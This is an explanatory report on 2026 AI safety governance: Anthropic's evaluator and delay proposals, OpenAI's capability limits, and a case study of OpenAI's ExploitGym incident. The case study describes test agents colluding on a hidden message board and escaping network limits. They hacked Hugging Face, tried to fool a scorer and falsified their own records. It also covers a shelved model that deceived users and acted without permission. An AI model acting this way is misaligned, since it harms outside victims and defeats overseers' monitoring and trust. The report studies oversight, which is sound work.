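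Schuett told Marketplace that the main obstacle was the lack of good tests. Competition law was another, because an agreement between companies to stop work could be illegal. He suggested that several developers could hire the same auditor and put the duty to pause into each contract. That might avoid an agreement between competitors, but the auditor's mistakes would then affect all of them. He wanted the scheme to become mandatory eventually.

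In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that the 2023 letter came too early. The models of that time couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people much, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous agents. He thinks they could now learn a great deal in an extra year or two. His plan starts with external evaluators in each company, moves to common standards and limits on the pace of progress among developers in democracies, and ends with attempts to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

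### Evaluators inside the company

Any agreement to slow down requires a way to check that everyone is keeping it. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators embedded in a company would have ongoing access much like an employee's. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI followed.

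Outsiders need this access because a developer can mislead them without writing anything false. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that Anthropic's reports may run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator who can read internal messages and question staff might find what the company left out.

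The blogger thezvi calls the commitment excellent but finds that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that mandatory risk reports would constrain a developer that wanted to evade them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

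A developer that chooses its own evaluator may choose a lenient one. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's earlier proposal for a law under which evaluators would be rated and assigned to companies. The law would also require developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, publish a risk report at least every six months, and report serious security incidents within 15 days.

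Amodei draws on the example of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Banking also shows that access alone doesn't ensure problems get fixed. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory findings unresolved. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. An AI evaluator who discovers a serious problem needs to know whom to tell, and that person needs the power to stop the work.

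### The delay of 30 November 2026

Nine months after it dropped its pledge, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, although no published rule required it to. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company moved staff to safety and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic also suspended general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

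ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) explains why Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial. He points to the narrow gaps between American developers and to Chinese models, which usually trail by no more than a year. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it.

The company now waits 14 days before a model can help build more capable successors. Amodei compares this wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

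The wait limits how many generations of models can follow one another in a year, but not how much more capable each generation can be. If a new generation takes six months, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by only 8%, and a 90-day wait by about half. If AI cut development to two weeks, the 14-day wait would double the cycle and the 90-day wait would make it more than seven times as long. However fast the systems worked, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. The rule therefore has little effect now but could have a large one if development speeds up.

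UNN attributes the gap between 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation to investor pressure. Another explanation is that a company loses much less by waiting when the law makes its rivals wait too. Both can be true, and either way a voluntary wait will probably be shorter than whoever sets it thinks best.

### OpenAI's answer

Later that day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

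According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI thinks people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they no longer understood what it was doing. The company therefore wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model does. This differs from testing whether one system is safe. OpenAI has also found that models get harder to monitor as they become more capable.

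OpenAI suggests using a model's perplexity, along with other tests, to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of 8 means that predicting the next piece of text is, on average, as hard as guessing among eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. OpenAI plans to publish its own progress on this measure, although the figures are commercially sensitive.

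Perplexity gives a precise figure even when a model has solved every task in a benchmark. But companies could compare their figures only if they used the same text and scoring method. A threshold based on perplexity alone can also miss dangerous improvements, because a model may become a much better agent through tools and further training without predicting text any better.

Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI wants common standards so that developers who take more time over safety don't lose out to those who move faster. The company had paused much of its own work in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether its rivals applied similar standards. This is a good argument for a shared rule, but the rule still needs specific terms. Altman calls the limits a "high-level idea". Downes (2026), in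 *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the essay, dismisses them as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The objection has some force, because a limit that can rise doesn't restrain anyone until someone specifies where it starts and who may raise it.

OpenAI's earlier plans had the same gap. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed the company's proposed framework for regulation and found it far more detailed on how federal law should override state law than on thresholds, measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models.

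### Too weak, unnecessary or self-interested

Some critics think Amodei's steps are far too small. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objects that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. He is partly right, because progress could speed up a great deal before even a 90-day wait had much effect. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, go further, arguing that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so approving models one at a time would let companies continue dangerous development with official approval.

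If they are right, better triggers won't help, and the remaining choice is whether to build such systems at all. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until federal rules exist. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build the technology first, because he values its benefits, and because he believes developers can build it safely. thezvi replies that the worry about other countries applies only to a pause they don't join, and asks whether Amodei would want a pause that included everybody. His answer would show how much his position depends on competition.

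Others think the proposals are unnecessary or would do harm. In August, the investor David Sacks had mocked Anthropic's ideas as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) answers in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Freedom Bunker reports objections from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He says the plan tries to align AI but ignores the officials who would hold the power to stop it, and that rules suited to companies with large legal teams would keep newcomers out.

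Officials do have incentives of their own. Suppose an official would take the blame for all 99 units of harm but get credit for only a tenth of the benefit of a safe release. That official's threshold would be about 0.1%, ten times stricter than the public's, whereas the developer's private threshold is about nine times too lax. Letting a court or another body review both approvals and refusals would help. A rule that applies only to frontier developers spares most small companies, although it could make it harder for one of them to reach the frontier.

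The charge of self-interest rests partly on timing. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before the essay appeared. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that in October the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors as a business risk. It adds that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or can check when the work counts as finished, and that Anthropic alone decides which research is exempt from the 14-day wait as safety work. An evaluator with access to plans and computing records could check all three. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, but this is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

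Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will back them. He says in Common Dreams that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models unless they posed an imminent catastrophic threat. Amodei says he will make passing his principles one of his top priorities. Bullock proposes writing a strong bill based on Amodei's essay and seeing whether the company supports it publicly.

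## One case from alert to decision: OpenAI from July to September 2026

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed incidents, whereas Anthropic chose the date of its delay in advance. OpenAI traced the most serious incident to its own agents only after the victim had disclosed it publicly.

That incident was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in it between 11 and 13 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack software through one specified flaw. OpenAI had left off many of its usual safeguards so that the test would show the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

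### From the first signs to 20 July

The trouble started in May. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training left notes for one another on an internal server meant only for supplying software packages. By 26 May, some had used the server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the internet access at about that time. Over the next eight weeks, the company made four decisions.

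| Date | Known | Suspected or not yet known | Options | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run were using the server to swap messages and probe the network | Agents had taken administrator control of the server the day before | Stop the run, isolate the server or carry on | Carry on |
| 5–7 July | Agents had taken control of the server and overloaded it | Whether agents would find another way | Repair and resume, also monitor the agents, or wait for an explanation of their behaviour | Repair and resume |
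| 17 July | AI agents of unknown origin had attacked Hugging Face | Whether OpenAI's agents were responsible | Ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, or also search its own agents' records | Ask about its data |
| 20 July | Agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems and held Hugging Face credentials | That they had carried out the attack | Wait for proof, or contact Hugging Face and stop the tests | Contact and stop |

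On 27 June, the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run. But even a modest suspicion was a good reason to stop, because stopping needlessly would have lost some test results they could reproduce later. They already had much of the evidence, because they had traced the activity to ExploitGym and seen the message board.

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the next incident, on 5 July, did not know about the message board or understand what it meant that agents were communicating. A colleague could have told them without running a new test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that some early signs should have triggered an earlier response and promises clearer rules about who can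 stop a run and who can approve its restart.

Before the restart on 7 July, staff had closed the route the agents had used and rebuilt the server, but nobody had explained why the agents kept attacking it. According to METR's timeline, the first new agents started at about 21:00 that day. Less than a day later, by 17:00 on 8 July, some were exchanging messages by a different route.

Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these were probably impossible. Of the tasks that agents later discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the others. Before giving agents days to work on the test, OpenAI could have found out from the test's records which tasks no model had solved. It could then have limited the time agents spent on them, but removing them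 all would have made the test less useful for measuring progress.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement.

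OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It already had reason to check its agents too, because its staff had found agents breaking into one of OpenAI's servers less than two weeks earlier. Only a handful of companies could have been running agents that skilled on that scale, so in hindsight even a quick search of OpenAI's records seems worthwhile.

On 19 July, an alarm about activity on OpenAI's own systems finally led the company to investigate. Nothing yet linked the activity to Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Its records also contained the name of OpenAI's server and an outside account that the agents had used. Several separate matches were very unlikely to be a coincidence. OpenAI announced its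 agents' involvement on 21 July.

The decision to stop came a week too late to protect Hugging Face, but it mattered for OpenAI's own systems, where agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI first stopped the ExploitGym runs. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of research models had stopped, and on 25 July the company also stopped training and using models derived from it. On 29 July, more than a week after the decision to stop, staff found one more version still running and shut it down.

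### The August pause

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was holding back its largest planned training run. It cited the attack on Hugging Face, which was evidence about how models behave. It also cited early evidence about their capabilities, which indicated that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills.

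This pause applied to models that had not taken part in the attack but depended on the same research infrastructure, whose weaknesses the attack had exposed. OpenAI had already shut down the research model behind most of the attack. According to Fortune, other research continued, as did work on customer products.

OpenAI spent the two weeks mostly on engineering. Help Net Security describes staff strengthening the research environments, attacking them to find weaknesses, and extending the monitoring. This work takes time, but it is not a study whose result could settle whether to continue.

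OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold because it first wanted to use smaller runs and tests to see how its models behaved, check that its safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment. These were sensible things to check, but the company's statement didn't specify any result that would have kept the run on hold. *Path to Astra* later reported that OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement. Outsiders have to rely on the company's word that the evidence was good enough.

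OpenAI could have run smaller tests of this kind before July, since they didn't depend on the attack. But the attack showed its staff what to look for, and they used it to improve the monitors that search models' written reasoning for similar behaviour.

The company said the changes came at "great cost". Experts told Fortune the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the value of the delayed research, which is harder for outsiders to judge.

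### What the agents were after

The agents' reason for attacking Hugging Face matters for deciding how to prevent another attack. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face thought the agents had been looking for answers to the test they were taking. Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On 26 August, METR and the research group Redwood Research published a different explanation, judging that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test would score them.

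Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher had spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

These records show that agents given impossible tasks soon looked for a way to cheat. Within hours of setting up the main message board, they had worked out how to produce the expected final answer to any task. But a published paper about ExploitGym led them to expect a second check, in which a program would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. So they tried to learn how this checker worked and how to fool it. Hugging Face seemed a promising place to look because it might store information about the scoring or records of earlier test runs.

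OpenAI's version of the test had no such checker. The agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

To estimate how common this motive was, METR looked at the 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals. An AI model read their records and tagged every reason it found for joining.

| Reason the AI model found | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
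| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents must have had both of the first two reasons. The model then picked one main motive for each agent, choosing the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier records for about 30%. With a sample of 100, the 95% interval around the first figure is roughly 50% to 70%, so chance alone is unlikely to have reversed the order. Tagging mistakes could have reversed it, because moving 15 agents from the first group to the second would produce a tie. METR had no time to check the tags carefully, and it says the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent could want an old test record for either purpose.

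The agents' actions are better evidence than the tags. They kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the final answers, which a simple search for those answers can't explain. An agent that expected the second check might still have wanted a genuine solution to copy. But many agents had already concluded that their tasks had no genuine solution, which favours METR's explanation.

METR cautiously concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by interest in the scorer. The records were far too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught Sol making errors and often accepting an agent's own view of its conduct. They saw no sign that Sol had lied to them but couldn't rule that out. They also couldn't run new experiments on the main research model, because OpenAI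 had locked it away.

The investigation also shows how much conclusions can depend on access. By the end of the first visit, the investigators had about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, they found that these records probably covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI checked and estimated the share at about 30%. It then supplied a much fuller set, and on the third visit the investigators could match 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in that set. They discovered only then that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions.

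OpenAI and the outside investigators still differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Its shorter account, published the same day, also gives this as a main reason for their behavior, but adds that thinking about the scorer led many agents to continue after they had the answer. The difference is now mostly one of emphasis, but it affects the choice of remedy. A developer can keep answers out of reach of agents that want them, but this won't help if the agents want to deceive a checker. In that case, the developer also has to worry about every other check the agents know of. Rewarding agents for reporting that a task is impossible should help in both cases, and OpenAI plans to expand training of this kind.

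The two reports also conflict over the falsified records. METR found at least 96 agents that had altered the records it was reading, all in small and obvious tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately read. Both can be right if the graders and monitors read different logs from the ones OpenAI gave METR. This matters because a monitor that reads falsified records could approve an action that never happened. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it had no chance to resolve the conflict.

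Misunderstanding doesn't explain the attack well, because agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside their task. Yet of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. A few agents refused. METR searched all the records and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did.

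Test-gaming explains most of this, but some agents also risked failing their own task to gather information for others, even though doing so would not raise their own score. OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents, and the company thinks the model carried this habit into situations where it was not wanted. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test used the board, so the 90% figure applies to agents already in contact with the others, not to the model in general.

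Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, went further in a personal essay in Planned Obsolescence, calling the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get. She said she was not speaking for METR or her fellow investigators.

### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent a query to a public chatbot. By 25 September, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models and much of its other work with them.

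Accounts differ on what caused the pause. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by the blogger thezvi, linked it to the chatbot query. An Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News stresses that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. Both may have contributed, but the chatbot query was the newer evidence, since OpenAI had held records of the summer incidents for months.

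The query to a chatbot was harmless and minor compared with the attack on Hugging Face, but it was evidence that the barriers OpenAI had spent August strengthening were still weak. Those barriers also protected every other run, so even a harmless escape can be a good reason for a wide pause. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose staff had thought it 20% likely that the new barriers were still generally weak. Suppose also that an agent would escape within a month 50% of the time if they were weak, and 2% of the time if they were mostly sound. One escape in that month would then raise the 20% to 86%.

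OpenAI also reacted much faster than in July. Its monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, whereas nine days had passed between the start of the attack on Hugging Face and the discovery that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Outsiders had no way to tell when it had met this condition. Like the two weeks in August, this pause was mainly for building protections.

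The Insider reported that training resumed on 1 October with OpenAI's most capable models cut off from the internet. The cut-off limits what a badly behaved agent can do, but it is not evidence that the models had become less inclined to break rules. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not supposed to have internet access either, so the cut-off works only if the barriers enforcing it hold. OpenAI had at least removed the package server that those agents had used to reach the internet.

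### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The September pause had not included this model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two kinds of test. In the interview, as thezvi quotes it, Jain said the new model was more deceptive, not always telling users truthfully what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even where that might be unsafe.

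OpenAI therefore knew that the model had got worse on its tests, and could suspect customers would see the same behaviour. It could have released the model anyway, released it with tighter limits, trained it further or dropped it. It dropped this version but hopes to train later models from the same base. Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users.

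OpenAI probably gave up little by holding the new model back. GPT-6 Astra had come out less than a month earlier, so a release would have added only the new model's improvements over it. In the release example, if customers already had 90% of the benefit from an older model, the risk threshold would fall from 1% to about 0.1%. A developer that releases models often can be strict about each one because holding one back loses little benefit.

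OpenAI could perhaps have gotten this evidence somewhat earlier by testing versions of the model during training, but it had the evidence before any customer used the model. In July, by contrast, an outside company was harmed and then gave OpenAI the clues it needed. OpenAI had been measuring how well the research model could attack software. It was not watching closely for what else the model might attack, and its monitors of written reasoning were not running on this test.

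Tests before release could not have protected Hugging Face, because the attack happened during a test of a model that OpenAI never planned to release. A short test could also have missed the agents' use of the message board, which became more likely the longer they worked on a task. OpenAI found that its standard instructions and software for customers can make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into computer infrastructure during ExploitGym. A test under those conditions would have made the model look far safer than it was in the laboratory.

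OpenAI's decision to shelve the model shows that it will sometimes act on a bad test result, but not that its tests catch most bad models, since a more careful system might have passed them. The decision is believable partly because it was commercially awkward, coming within a week of Anthropic releasing a strong new model. But the only evidence for the test results is OpenAI's own account.

### Checking OpenAI's account

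The best-supported part of OpenAI's account is that its agents attacked Hugging Face, because Hugging Face's records match OpenAI's. METR's reading of the agents' records independently supports OpenAI's account of the attack's scale and of how the agents worked together. OpenAI's admissions that it missed warnings are also fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent such admissions, although it could understate what it missed.

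Other claims are harder to check. OpenAI itself ran the replay in which its new monitoring caught the attack early. It also says the attack did not affect its customers' data and its leaders did not know about the message board on 5 July. An investigator would need internal messages and interviews to test the claim about its leaders, and METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the company had handled the incident.

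OpenAI set the limits of METR's work, which covered 26 June to 13 July. METR saw only one agent's record from before 6 July and relied on OpenAI's assurance that nothing important was missing from that period. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing. It admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting choices, but it stands by its conclusions.

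Only OpenAI has investigated why the research model behaved this way. The company reviewed past training and found that cheating and attempts to probe off-limits systems had increased during a run that contributed to the model. In some cases, training had rewarded this behavior. OpenAI still calls the attack an outlier that resulted from a rare combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. The training records suggest that the underlying tendency to cheat and probe was not rare, although that combination may well be.

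According to The Decoder, METR would like such incidents to be investigated more fully. Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR, which spent six days at OpenAI, acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

Public accounts also changed as the companies learned more. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, and that Astra was not involved. He argues that corrections are fine if companies date them and make them openly. The technical report then added that on 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model from Astra's family had regained administrator control of OpenAI's package server, using material that the earlier agents had left behind.
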